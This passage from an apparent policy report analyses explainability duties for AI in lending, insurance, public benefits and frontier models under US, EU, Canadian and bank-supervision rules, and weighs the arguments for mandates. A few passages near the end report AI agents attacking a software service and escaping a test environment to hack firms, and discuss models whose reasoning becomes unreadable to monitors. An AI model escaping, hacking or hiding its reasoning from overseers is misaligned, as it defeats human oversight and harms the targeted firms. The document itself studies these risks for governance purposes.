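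The act requires less of lenders, however. A lender that already sends a federal refusal notice only has to add information about the tool and the applicant's rights, and send it within 30 days. The draft rule on accurate explanations would therefore probably do little for loan applicants. The gaps are even wider in health insurance, because the act largely exempts organizations covered by the federal health privacy law. Patients like those whose care NaviHealth's algorithm helped to limit would get little from it.

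Some of the draft's examples are also vague. It accepts "health condition information" as a specific reason for a refusal, but this doesn't tell the person which condition counted against her or whether the record of it is accurate. She would have to request her data to find out.

Business groups think the rules go too far. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects for the US Chamber of Commerce to the October revision's presumption that a tool influenced a decision if the reviewer saw its output about the person and the outcome agreed with that output. Crenshaw argues that this penalizes accurate tools, since a reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. That can happen, but the apartment experiments suggest that people who see a model's figure tend to move toward it. A firm can also rebut the presumption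 by showing that its reviewer examined the case independently. Having reviewers decide before they see the output would be good evidence of that.

The Chamber also opposes giving people their scores, because competitors or fraudsters could use them to work out the model. This worry is realistic for a simple model. A formula with three inputs and no penalties has four unknown numbers, so four applicants who shared their data and exact scores could usually solve for all of them. A large model would take far more scores to reconstruct. Whether this is harmful depends partly on whether one thinks formulas should be secret, and people who worked out the formula could also find its mistakes.

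Consumer groups, including the privacy organization EPIC, have asked for stronger rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 the attorney general must give firms 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. Crenshaw quotes the department as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. A firm whose explanations are merely poor may face little risk of enforcement.

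### The effect of putting a person in between

These laws differ most in how much a human decision-maker changes what the applicant can demand. California's new rules, which also take effect on January 1, 2027, are the narrowest. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only if a tool substantially replaces human judgment. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The table shows roughly when someone is entitled to an explanation:

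| Law | The model decides alone | A person nearly always follows the score | A person treats the score as one factor among several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (credit) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes | Yes, if the person draws strongly on it | Probably not |
| Consumer Credit Directive (credit) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 (hiring, for example) | Yes | Yes | Probably |
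| Colorado | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the score affected the outcome |
| California | Yes | Probably | No |

If the law drops the duty to explain a decision when a human takes part in it, a firm can avoid explaining its decisions by hiring reviewers. This exemption would be reasonable if reviewers reliably caught the model's mistakes, but the experiments on oversight give little reason to assume they do. Regulation B avoids the problem by requiring creditors to give reasons whether a person or a model made the decision.

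### What the rights have achieved

The American duty is the oldest, yet there is surprisingly little evidence that people learn what they need from the notices. Courts have not drawn a clear line between adequate and vague reasons either. In 1983, in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation*, an appeals court ruled that telling a man his credit references were "insufficient" was too vague. Three years later, in *Higgins v. J.C. Penney*, a trial court accepted "type of bank references" and "type of credit references", which seem no more useful to an applicant than the reason Fischl was given.

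False reasons may be a bigger problem than vague ones, because an applicant can't tell when a clearly worded reason is false. In January 2025, the federal bureau reported that its examiners had directed some credit card lenders to test and validate the methods they used to pick principal reasons. Lenders should have done this before sending any notices. The report doesn't show how many of the reasons were wrong.

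Courts in Europe have mostly not required reasons for the individual result. Górski, drawing on Metikos and Ausloos's review of the case law, describes cases in which people demanded source code or scoring formulas. The courts weighed these demands against business secrecy and generally concluded that people don't need enough information to recalculate their score. An appeals court in Amsterdam required disclosure only of the factors' overall weights across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view.

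Overall weights can mislead. Górski notes that a model may give income half the weight on average, while credit history decides a particular case. Explanations based on overall weights are harder to defend since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which requires companies to explain the principles they actually applied to the person's own data. But the ruling came more than five years after an Austrian court first ruled for the customer, who had been refused a phone contract worth €10 a month, and few people would pursue a refusal for that long.

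Data protection authorities can act faster. In 2023, Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 after it automatically rejected a credit card application from a customer with a high income and a good credit score. When he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring. Górski describes the Berlin authority as the first to require a justification of the decision itself.

The rights may do more by prompting companies to change in advance than by being used. Górski reports that banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough, and that legal requirements are one of the main reasons organizations adopt rules on explanation. SCHUFA announced in 2025 that it would introduce a score with 12 criteria that consumers could follow and add up themselves. The lawsuits probably contributed, though SCHUFA's scores are so widely disliked that it has other reasons to make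 them easier to understand. But even in banks that use readable models, it is usually technical staff who read them, to improve the model, rather than customers.

Different laws require different things from an explanation, so better technical methods would not settle what the law requires. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compared several areas of European law, including data protection, product safety and the duties of company directors, and found that each required explanations with different properties. It also found that current methods did not fully meet any of these requirements, especially those for correctness and for indicating how certain an explanation is.

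### Górski's case for justification

Górski thinks the law should stop treating the output of explanation methods as an answer to the customer. Developers made these methods for their own use. In the studies he cites, lawyers who saw text with the most influential passages highlighted did not know how to interpret it, because they were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument. A bank that sends its customers highlighted text or a list of weights may formally comply with the law without telling them anything they can use, which Górski calls a regulatory fiction.

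Górski's alternative starts from a distinction between how someone reaches a decision and how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and the argument that connects them, but nobody expects her to describe which neurons fired or what mood she was in. If she relies on an expert, she can't just write that the expert has decided. Górski wants a bank that buys a credit score to meet the same standard. It should explain which data were used and why they are relevant, how the score was built and applied, and how this fits the customer's circumstances and the rules on lending.

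A justification like this would give the customer much stronger grounds for contesting the decision. Suppose the bank writes that it refused her because one missed payment and debts of 45% together make repayment doubtful under its lending policy. She could show that the payment belonged to someone else, that she has since paid off a loan, or that the policy is illegal. If the bank gave her only a SHAP share of −50, she would need further explanation to make any of these arguments.

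The justification may be plausible but unfaithful, like the universities' talk of "leadership". If the model marked the applicant down because of her district, a plausible paragraph about her debts would hide that better than a chart of weights would. A chart can be unfaithful too, as Górski rightly says, but dropping the technical explanation altogether would remove one of the few ways to check the bank's justification.

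Justifying a decision and explaining the model can work together if the bank has to give the customer a justification and keep technical evidence for it on file. The model should have used every factor the bank cites, and changing any of those factors should change the score. The bank should also test whether factors it did not cite would have changed the result. These tests would not prove that the reasons are complete, especially when inputs are correlated, but they would expose a justification that someone invented after the decision.

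Such checks will matter more if banks automate the writing of justifications. Górski is working on a system in which a language model drafts the justification from the facts of a case and the output of the technical methods, with logical rules from credit experts meant to keep it from making things up. Such rules could stop the draft from citing a debt that doesn't exist, but banks would also have to test the scoring model itself to stop the draft from citing a real debt that made no difference.

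## What the law asks of developers, operators and supervised firms

A customer's right to an explanation begins after the bank has refused her, and by then the bank may be unable to find out why its model scored her as it did. Other laws therefore impose duties in advance on the providers that develop AI systems, the deployers that use them, and the banks and insurers whose models financial supervisors inspect. For high-risk systems and bank models, the rules call for some degree of explanation but let the company decide how deep it should go. They don't require any explanation for the most capable general-purpose models.

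### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and the foreseeable risks. Some information is required only "where applicable" or "when appropriate", including information that helps to explain an output and figures on how well the system works for particular groups of people.

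Suppose a software company sells the invented loan model to a bank, and a loan officer sees a score of 533. The company could give the bank the whole formula, add SHAP shares to every score, or just provide a table showing that 20% of past applicants with similar scores failed to repay. With only the table, the loan officer could interpret the score in the sense of knowing what it predicts, but wouldn't know why this applicant got it. Article 13 doesn't say which of these three options is enough.

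The article ties the necessary degree of transparency to the duties of providers and deployers in Section 3 of Chapter III of the Act. The individual's right to an explanation, Article 86, is in a different chapter. A provider could therefore argue that it doesn't have to design its system to help the bank answer customers. The bank could reply that it can't use a score "appropriately" if it can't meet its other legal duties.

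Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. The provider must deliver it in a form that enables them to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| The overseer must be able to | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice faults | Whether this takes any knowledge of how the model computes its outputs |
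| Remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Whether awareness has to change anyone's decisions |
| Interpret its output correctly | Which explanation method to use, if any |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | How much time the overseer gets for this |
| Interrupt it with a stop button or similar, so that it halts in a safe state | What warning should prompt the overseer to press it |

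For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, the article specifically requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this for police and border control if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

Neither article requires the provider to test whether overseers catch mistakes. The clinicians who saw the biased model's heatmaps had an interpretation tool and were free to disregard the output, but they still did worse than without AI. A provider could cite such a heatmap as evidence of compliance.

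The provider also can't control what happens in the deployer's offices. It can build an override button, but a manager can use targets to punish people for pressing it, as former NaviHealth employees described. Article 26 partly covers this by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Courts may have to decide whether someone has that authority if she could lose her job for using it.

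Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. The agent that deleted a file from a company's servers would probably not qualify unless the servers ran something like a power grid.

### New dates and missing standards

Articles 13 and 14 are among the duties for high-risk AI systems that the July 2026 amendment postponed, so no company has to comply with them yet. According to the National Law Review, the amendment took effect six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply. Those duties will now apply from December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028.

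According to the Data Protection Report (2026), the delay gives the EU's standardization committee time to publish technical standards on how providers can comply. These standards matter because the articles are so broadly worded. Under the Act, a provider is presumed to comply if it follows a standard that the EU has published in its Official Journal. If the table of repayment rates counted as sufficient transparency under a standard, a bank would find it hard to insist on more. Engineers and company representatives on the committee may therefore end up deciding how much explanation the law requires.

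### Model-risk rules for banks

Bank supervisors have worked on the problem for longer. A bank that underestimates its losses can fail, so supervisors want to know whether the models behind its estimates are sound. In 2001, the Basel Committee was preparing to let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. It warned that a "black box" that staff don't understand well does not inspire confidence.

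A September 2025 paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute compares model-risk guidance from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of the guidance documents don't mention explainability, but it is implicit in their requirements. Senior managers have to understand models well enough to challenge them. Developers have to document a model's theory, assumptions and limits. Validators who did not build the model have to judge whether its design makes sense.

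This works for a logistic regression. A validator can look at the weight on late payments and ask whether it has the right sign and a plausible size. A large language model has no such weight to check. BIS describes several further difficulties:

- The model may give different answers to the same question, because it picks each word partly at random.
- If it updates itself as new data arrives, nobody has defined when it has changed enough to need a new validation.
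- For some of its tasks, validators have no agreed correct answers to test it against.
- The guidance rarely distinguishes between what a manager, a customer and a supervisor need to know.

Banks also have to apply the rules most strictly to their riskiest models, and complexity counts toward a model's risk rating, so they must do the most to explain the models that are hardest to explain. BIS finds this somewhat ironic. It seems reasonable if the bank could have chosen a simpler model, but it becomes a problem when only an opaque model can do the job.

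### Tiers, waivers and capital

BIS proposes matching the required explainability to the risk of each use, so a tool that decides on loans would need to be much more explainable than one that summarizes internal memos. For critical decisions, supervisors could require models that are interpretable by design, or several explanation methods together, since a single method may not be informative enough. A bank that preferred a complex model would have to show how much better the model performs than simpler ones in a range of scenarios.

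The paper suggests a waiver for models that fall short of the explainability standard. A bank could use such a model if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models and the shortfall is limited. The bank would have to adopt safeguards such as frequent stability tests, monitoring of outputs, human oversight, and circuit breakers that halt the model in extreme situations. It would also have to be ready to stop using the model quickly if flaws appeared.

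The pneumonia network that researchers refused to use on patients shows how such a waiver might go wrong. It was so much more accurate than logistic regression that it could well have passed the performance test. Stability tests would not have exposed the asthma fault, since the network would have rated asthmatics as low-risk every time. A circuit breaker would not have tripped either, because these patients were not extreme cases. Monitoring outcomes would probably have revealed the fault, but only after hospitals had sent asthmatics home. Supervisors would also struggle to judge whether a shortfall is "limited" because, as BIS itself notes, there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct.

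For models that determine a bank's capital, BIS suggests another safeguard that doesn't depend on understanding them. Under the international rules known as Basel III, a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement only so far below the result of the standard method. In simplified form:

required capital = max(model's figure, floor × standard figure)

Under Basel III, a bank that uses its own model must hold at least 72.5% of the capital that the standard method requires. If the standard method gives €100 million and the bank's model gives €60 million, the bank needs €72.5 million. BIS suggests a higher minimum for opaque models. If that minimum were, for illustration, 90%, the bank would need €90 million, so an error in the model could do less damage. This is a sensible way to protect the bank's creditors, but it doesn't help a customer whom the model wrongly refuses.

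### Canada and the United States move apart

Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has since added explainability to its rules. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* takes effect on May 1, 2027, for all federally regulated banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies. It covers every kind of model, including those bought from other firms, but models with negligible risk can be exempt from most of the requirements.

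Explainability comes up at four stages. If a bank wants to use a neural network for loans, the model's owner should first consider how much explainability this use requires, and whether a "black box" needs other controls. The bank's development standards should include explainability requirements, which may depend on the model's autonomy and its effect on customers. An independent reviewer should confirm that the outputs are "appropriately explainable". When the bank deploys the model, it should give the explanations to the people who need them.

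The guideline doesn't specify a method or a minimum level of explainability. The bank decides how much is appropriate and can approve a model with known weaknesses if it adds compensating controls or justifies the decision. A careless bank could set itself an easy standard, but it would have to document that standard where a supervisor can read it, and an independent reviewer would have had a chance to object.

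American regulators, by contrast, replaced their 2011 guidance on April 17, 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the principle of effective challenge and mentions interpretability measures as one way to check whether a model is sound. However, it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

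The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a scorecard with twelve inputs but not a language model that reads loan applications. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general risk-management duties still apply to such tools. The OCC, which regulates national banks, promised a public request for information on these kinds of AI "in the near future" in its matching bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The request was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

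The same bulletin withdrew an OCC handbook that BIS had cited as an example seven months earlier. The handbook had called for a decision on whether a model was explainable enough for its particular use. By contrast, when firms asked OSFI about generative AI, it told them its principles don't vary with the type of algorithm.

### Rules for the most capable models

The EU, California and New York each have their own rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These rules rely on disclosure, risk assessment and incident reports, and the EU's also involve testing. None requires a developer to be able to interpret its model or to keep the model's reasoning readable.

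The EU's rules are the most demanding. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the few models that could cause very large-scale harm. A developer that signs must write down in advance what level of risk it will accept, and evaluate the model before release. If the risk is too high, the developer must reduce it and assess the model again. It reports all this to the EU's AI Office.

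According to an analysis by ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization, the code includes transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning among the safety measures a developer can use. The developer may instead choose other measures, such as filtering the training data or releasing the model in stages.

The code could still lead to stronger duties indirectly. Under the code, appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. If probes became standard practice among leading developers, a developer that didn't use them might have to explain why. Developers must also reassess their safety framework when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined it, for example because a safeguard has become much less effective. Suppose a developer relies on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and its next model writes down less of its reasoning, as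 GPT-6 Astra does. The developer would probably have to reassess its framework and give the AI Office any updated version within five business days. But a developer that had never counted the monitor as a safeguard could lose readable reasoning without triggering this duty.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information about these models, obtain access to them or order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Its staff could in principle examine a model's internals, though they would have only the same immature methods as everyone else.

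California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. *California Enacts SB-53* (Mayer Brown, 2025) describes four main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before they release a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency, which here means disclosure. The law firm Steptoe notes that earlier proposals would have included outside audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI. Lawmakers therefore dropped the kill switch, which would let people stop a model without an explanation of how it works, and the outside auditors, who were the most likely to check what developers report.

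New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Reporting depends on monitoring, since a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. If models become harder to monitor, the state could receive fewer reports even as incidents increase.

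### A bank that uses another company's model

Even a clear duty to explain does little if the company that owes the explanation has no access to the model. Suppose a bank licenses loan software from a small vendor. The software sends each application, with instructions, to a language model that a large AI developer runs on its own servers, and then turns the answer into a recommendation. The bank refuses an applicant in September, and she asks why in November. The evidence is spread over three companies:

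| Evidence | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|
| The application and the recommendation | The bank |
| The instructions, any documents the software added, and the cutoff for approval | The vendor, if it kept them |
| The exact version of the model | The AI developer, and the vendor if it made a note of it |
| The model's full written reasoning | The AI developer |
| The parameters and activations | The AI developer |

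Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis from November 2026, that companies that connect their software to an AI service often log the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds behind a particular result. In a British survey that BIS cites, half of the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from other companies.

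The bank could still investigate from outside whether the applicant's district mattered, by running her application 100 times as it was and 100 times with a different district. If the model refused her 70 times in the first set and 50 times in the second, the 20-percentage-point difference would have a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 33, so the district almost certainly mattered. But if the AI developer had replaced the model in October, the test would show only how the new model treats her.

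Under the AI Act, the vendor is the provider of this high-risk system, so it would owe the bank the transparency that Article 13 requires. The AI developer owes the vendor less. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers documentation that helps companies build on a model and meet their own duties. This documentation describes the model in general, so the vendor can't learn from it why the model refused one applicant. If the bank built the software itself and put it into service under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer, and would have to meet Article 13 for a system whose most important part it could not inspect.

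Financial regulators differ widely on how well a bank must understand a model it buys. BIS reports that the United Arab Emirates treats a purchased model as unfit for use if the bank doesn't fully understand it. Taken literally, this would rule out every large language model. Japan accepts validation based on the best information available. The new American guidance acknowledges that vendors may withhold code and data, and advises banks to learn what they can about the model's design and to monitor its results.

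OSFI, Canada's federal financial regulator, mostly rejected firms' requests for leniency. In its published replies, it made no exception for "black box" models from other companies or for vendors that refuse to share documentation. It also gave firms no grace period for validating vendors' updates, though firms may allow limited uses before validation is complete. Each institution has to obtain adequate documentation and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

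This puts pressure on vendors through their customers, which may work for a large bank that can take its business elsewhere. A small insurer has little influence over an AI developer with millions of other customers, and may have to either use a model it can't explain or go without one. Even if the AI developer handed over the model version, the full reasoning text and the parameters, the bank might still not know why the model refused the applicant, because the developer doesn't know either.

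## Weighing whether to require explainability

If even the developer doesn't know why its model refused a loan applicant, a legislator can let the bank use the model anyway or forbid it until someone can give the reason. Forbidding it would be one form of explainability mandate, which is a legal duty to be able to explain a model or its decisions to a named recipient and to a stated standard. People arguing about such mandates often have different ones in mind. A duty to tell an applicant why the bank refused her has little in common with a duty to know what every part of a language model computes, so a sound objection to the second may not apply to the first.

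### Reasons that people can use

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need explanations to look after their own interests when they deal with powerful institutions. Someone who knows a bank's lending rules can plan, for example by paying off a debt before she applies for a loan. If the bank refuses her, she can use its reasons to show that it made a mistake or that its rule is unfair. Vredenburgh calls this informed self-advocacy.

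Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* describes the case of Angela Lipps, whom officers in Tennessee arrested in July 2025 on fraud and theft charges from North Dakota after AI linked her to the case. She spent more than five months in jails in the two states before a judge dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve. Someone in her position needs to learn early that software produced the link and what evidence supports it, because a lawyer can't challenge evidence they don't know about.

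She doesn't need to know how the software works internally, though. An alibi would probably help her more than a heatmap. The argument from self-advocacy therefore supports a duty to disclose the role of AI and the grounds for a decision much more strongly than a duty to interpret the model. It does require the reasons to be faithful, because an applicant who receives a false reason may spend two years paying off the wrong debt.

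Critics can reply that few people use such rights, as the low number of insurance appeals suggests. But Vredenburgh's argument doesn't depend on whether giving reasons reduces the total number of errors. One can believe a bank owes its customers reasons even if giving them doesn't reduce its mistakes.

The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* (2026) extends the argument from customers to citizens. It warns that without safeguards in federal law, AI will make it hard for the public to understand how power is used. If a state agency uses a model to decide who gets benefits and nobody can say what policy the model applies, voters can't judge that policy. They would need to know the model's overall rule, which is harder to provide than the reasons for one decision. Some skeptics of regulation accept the case for transparency in the courts. *How (and how not) to fix AI*, from the free-market R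 Street Institute, supports transparency rules for risk scores in criminal justice, even though such rules may reveal little about how advanced systems work.

### Whether firms would explain enough without a law

Explanations also reveal hidden faults, as the readable pneumonia model did. But firms already have reasons to look for faults, which can cost them money and lead to lawsuits, so a mandate helps only if they would otherwise look too little.

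Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, use an economic model to show why they might. A firm uses an algorithm that may harm the public, and a regulator sometimes audits it. The firm chooses how explainable to make the algorithm, x, and how likely it is to comply with the law, p. It tries to minimize

C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) × m × η(x) × F

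C(x) is the cost of changing how explainable the algorithm is, including any loss of accuracy. Ψ is the cost of compliance, which falls as the algorithm becomes more explainable, because the firm's staff can see what is wrong. The rest is the expected fine, which is the product of the chance of a violation (1 − p), the chance of an audit (m), the chance that the audit detects the violation (η), and the fine (F).

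Explainability has two opposite effects on the expected fine. It helps the firm prevent violations, but it also helps the auditor prove them. In the following invented example, the regulator audits one firm in five before it releases its algorithm, the fine is €10 million, and an undetected violation does €50 million of harm:

| | Opaque algorithm | Explainable, large improvement | Explainable, small improvement |
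|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation | 10% | 2% | 5% |
| Chance that an audit detects it | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Firm's expected fine | €40,000 | €32,000 | €80,000 |
| Expected harm to the public | €4.8 million | €0.84 million | €2.1 million |

The large improvement saves the public almost €4 million but saves the firm only €8,000 in expected fines, so the firm has little reason to pay for it. The small improvement saves the public €2.7 million but doubles the firm's expected fine. Unless explainability also saved the firm enough in compliance costs, the firm would do better to keep the algorithm opaque or even make it harder to understand.

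Requiring firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are may not solve this. The regulator might trust explainable firms and audit them less, which would reward them. But it might audit them more, because those audits are more likely to succeed, and firms that expected this would invest less in explainability. If auditors can detect nothing in an opaque algorithm, the firm invests in neither explainability nor compliance. Lambin and Raizonville suggest considering a minimum standard of explainability in that case, though they acknowledge that someone would first have to define and measure it. They also note that firms would have much stronger incentives if they had to prove their own innocence. Colorado's draft rules come close to this, since a deployer that can't accurately explain its principal reasons does not comply.

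Competition might also lead firms to offer explanations. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, model two firms whose customers want quality, low prices and explanations. What a customer gains from buying is

V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d

V is the product's basic value, q is its quality, θ is how much this customer cares about quality, and p is now the price. The level of explanation, ξ, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The distance d measures how poorly the firm's kind of explanation suits the customer, and t measures how much a poor fit bothers people.

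The result is milder than the paper's title suggests. If the regulator chooses the right level, a mandate generally leaves society at least as well off as a rule that lets firms opt out, though it does no better when people mind a poor fit only a little. Requiring full explanation, however, can hurt everyone, because differences between the firms' explanations help them avoid competing on price alone. Suppose the firms' quality is equal, their explanations suit opposite kinds of customer, and t is €100. In this model, each firm can charge €100 above its running costs if neither explains anything, €10 if ξ is 0.9, and nothing extra if ξ is 1. In the last case, neither firm can recover what it spent on quality, so both leave the market.

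This is a reason to be careful about full explanation, but the model leaves out most of what the debate is about. It assumes that explanations are free, don't reduce accuracy and don't reveal secrets. It also assumes that every customer buys from one of the two firms, so nobody is refused. It doesn't include applicants who contest a refusal or experts who discover a dangerous rule about asthma. Even though explanations are free in the model, Mohammadi and colleagues find that unregulated firms in some markets would withhold part of them.

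The two papers make opposite assumptions about cost, and each is realistic for some products. SHAP software is free, but redesigning a model so that people can read it costs money. Both papers are theoretical, and there is little direct evidence on how much firms invest in explainability. In a 2019 McKinsey survey that Lambin and Raizonville cite, 39% of respondents recognized explainability as a risk and 21% said they were addressing it. These figures fit their prediction that firms underinvest, but the survey is old and relies on what companies said about themselves.

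### Steering developers toward readable designs

A mandate could also influence which models developers build. They would spend fairly little to explain a system that reasons in plain text or in concepts that people share, but much more to explain one that reasons in ways nobody can follow. The financial burden would therefore fall most heavily on the systems that could most easily deceive their overseers. The explanations wouldn't have to be perfect. Separate, well-tested AI systems could produce them by varying a model's inputs and reporting what changes its answers.

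Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that advances in AI capability must not reduce scrutability, meaning people's ability to examine what a system does and why. They cite several incidents from 2026. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, and Google's Gemini escaped another company's test environment and hacked several firms.

Competition can push developers to make their models harder to understand. A Taiwanese commentary on yam News describes HybridAgent, a design from October 2026 that moves a model's internal reasoning out of text and reportedly makes that reasoning about three times cheaper. A developer that voluntarily keeps its models' reasoning easy to monitor, as Korbak and colleagues ask, may lose customers to one that doesn't. A law could hold both to the same requirement, at least within one country.

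Such a law would be hard to write well. A broad duty would burden harmless software, and a narrow one would leave gaps for developers to exploit. Companies and regulators would keep arguing over whether an explanation was good enough. Varying a model's inputs also works much better for explaining a loan refusal than for finding out whether an agent would seize power if it could. The agent's answer may depend on what it has worked out about its own situation, which small changes to the question won't reveal.

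A rule about a measurable design feature looks more practical than a general duty to explain. Redwood Research has proposed that AI companies disclose how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow. Its paper *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a measure, first defined by researchers at Google DeepMind, of how much step-by-step computation a model can do without putting it into words. In the simplified 28-layer example, the measure would be 28 steps. It shows how much reasoning a model could leave unwritten, but not whether the model is hiding anything. Steering models is therefore a decent reason for modest design rules but a weak reason for a general explainability mandate, which might slow safe and dangerous systems alike.

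### Unavailable explanations and lost accuracy

Opponents are right that requiring a full explanation would amount to banning large language models. The harm would depend on the use. If a state banned language models from setting bail, its courts could still use short, readable rules like the one that matched COMPAS. If it banned them everywhere, it would lose chatbots and programming tools, whose output people can often check for themselves.

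Most supporters of a mandate would accept less than full explanation. A weaker requirement avoids the ban but makes it easier to comply by submitting plausible text that has little to do with the model. To answer this objection, supporters therefore have to say which standard they want and what would count as failing it, rather than just promise to be reasonable.

Even a standard that developers can meet may make models less accurate. The ethicist Alex John London made this argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience and testing showed that it was effective. If an opaque model misses 40 of every 1,000 cancers and the best readable one misses 60, requiring the readable model leads to 20 more missed cancers per 1,000. The requirement can be justified on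 medical grounds only if being able to read the model helps doctors catch at least that many.

Whether opaque models are more accurate than readable ones depends largely on the data. Rudin's comparisons suggest that the difference is often small or absent for tables of incomes, ages or test results. It is likely to be larger for scans and free text. A legislator could reasonably require readable models for credit scores and accept opaque ones for reading X-rays.

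The comparison with aspirin also holds only if someone has tested the opaque model as thoroughly as a drug. Accuracy on hospital records can't replace such a test, because it hid the asthma fault. Evidence on how medical AI performs after release is often weak. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 692 AI devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that the documents for only 62 included a forward-looking study of how the device performed once on the market. London's argument is persuasive for a model that has been through good trials, but much less so for one whose maker has neither explained it nor tested it on patients.

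### False assurance

Bad explanations can be worse than none. *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that a heatmap may show which part of an X-ray mattered to a model without showing whether the model drew the right conclusion from it. Doctors tend to settle that question with their own assumptions. The paper recommends that hospitals test models thoroughly rather than rely on explanations to justify individual decisions.

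Ben Green (2022) makes a similar case against human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect. The policies then make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and shift the blame to the employees who work with the algorithms.

Suppose a government agency makes 300 errors in 10,000 decisions without AI. A model would make 500, and a reviewer with good explanations could reduce the total to 345, as in the earlier example. If the agency was going to use the model anyway, the explanations prevent 155 errors. But if it adopts the model only because the law treats explanations as a sufficient safeguard, it makes 45 more errors than before. A study that compared only reviewers with and without explanations would not measure this harm.

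The experiment with clinicians and a biased model supports the false-assurance argument. But that argument applies to explanations used as a safeguard, and it isn't a reason for a bank to stop telling people why it refused them. Green also proposes a remedy that supporters of a mandate could adopt, which is to require an agency to show evidence that human oversight works before relying on it.

Someone would have to enforce an explainability requirement. Meehan (2023), in *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability*, warns that companies spend large sums on disclosures that often go unread or have the important details in fine print. Large firms can afford this more easily than small ones, and they can hire lobbyists to shape the rules. Meehan wants a funded agency that commissions independent audits and can fine both companies and their leaders. Without one, a mandate could give the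 public more documents while reducing the competition that dominant companies face.

### The comparison with human decision-makers

People can't fully explain their decisions either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that demands on algorithms can exceed what anyone asks of people. Mohammadi and colleagues report that Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google, has argued that humans are not very good at explaining their decisions, and that watching an AI system's outputs over time may be a better way to judge it. A hospital lets a surgeon operate because she has passed exams and has a good record, without requiring an explanation of how her brain works.

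This is a good objection to requiring an explanation of a model's internal computation wherever the model is used. It doesn't apply to requiring reasons for a refusal, which American lenders must already give applicants even if a loan officer made the decision.

There are also grounds for holding models to a higher standard than people in some respects. An unfair loan officer affects the few hundred people they see each year, and an applicant can try another bank. But if most banks buy the same model, she may face the same unfairness at each of them. People who check the work of doctors and judges share much of their background and can guess where a colleague is likely to go wrong, but nobody has that kind of experience with a new model.

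Models are also easier to examine than people in certain ways. A bank can rerun an application through a model with a different district as often as it likes, while a loan officer would remember the first attempt. It seems fair to ask for more evidence where it is easy to get. This is a stronger reason to require tests on models than to require accounts of their internals, which are hard to produce and often unavailable.

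### Permission without understanding

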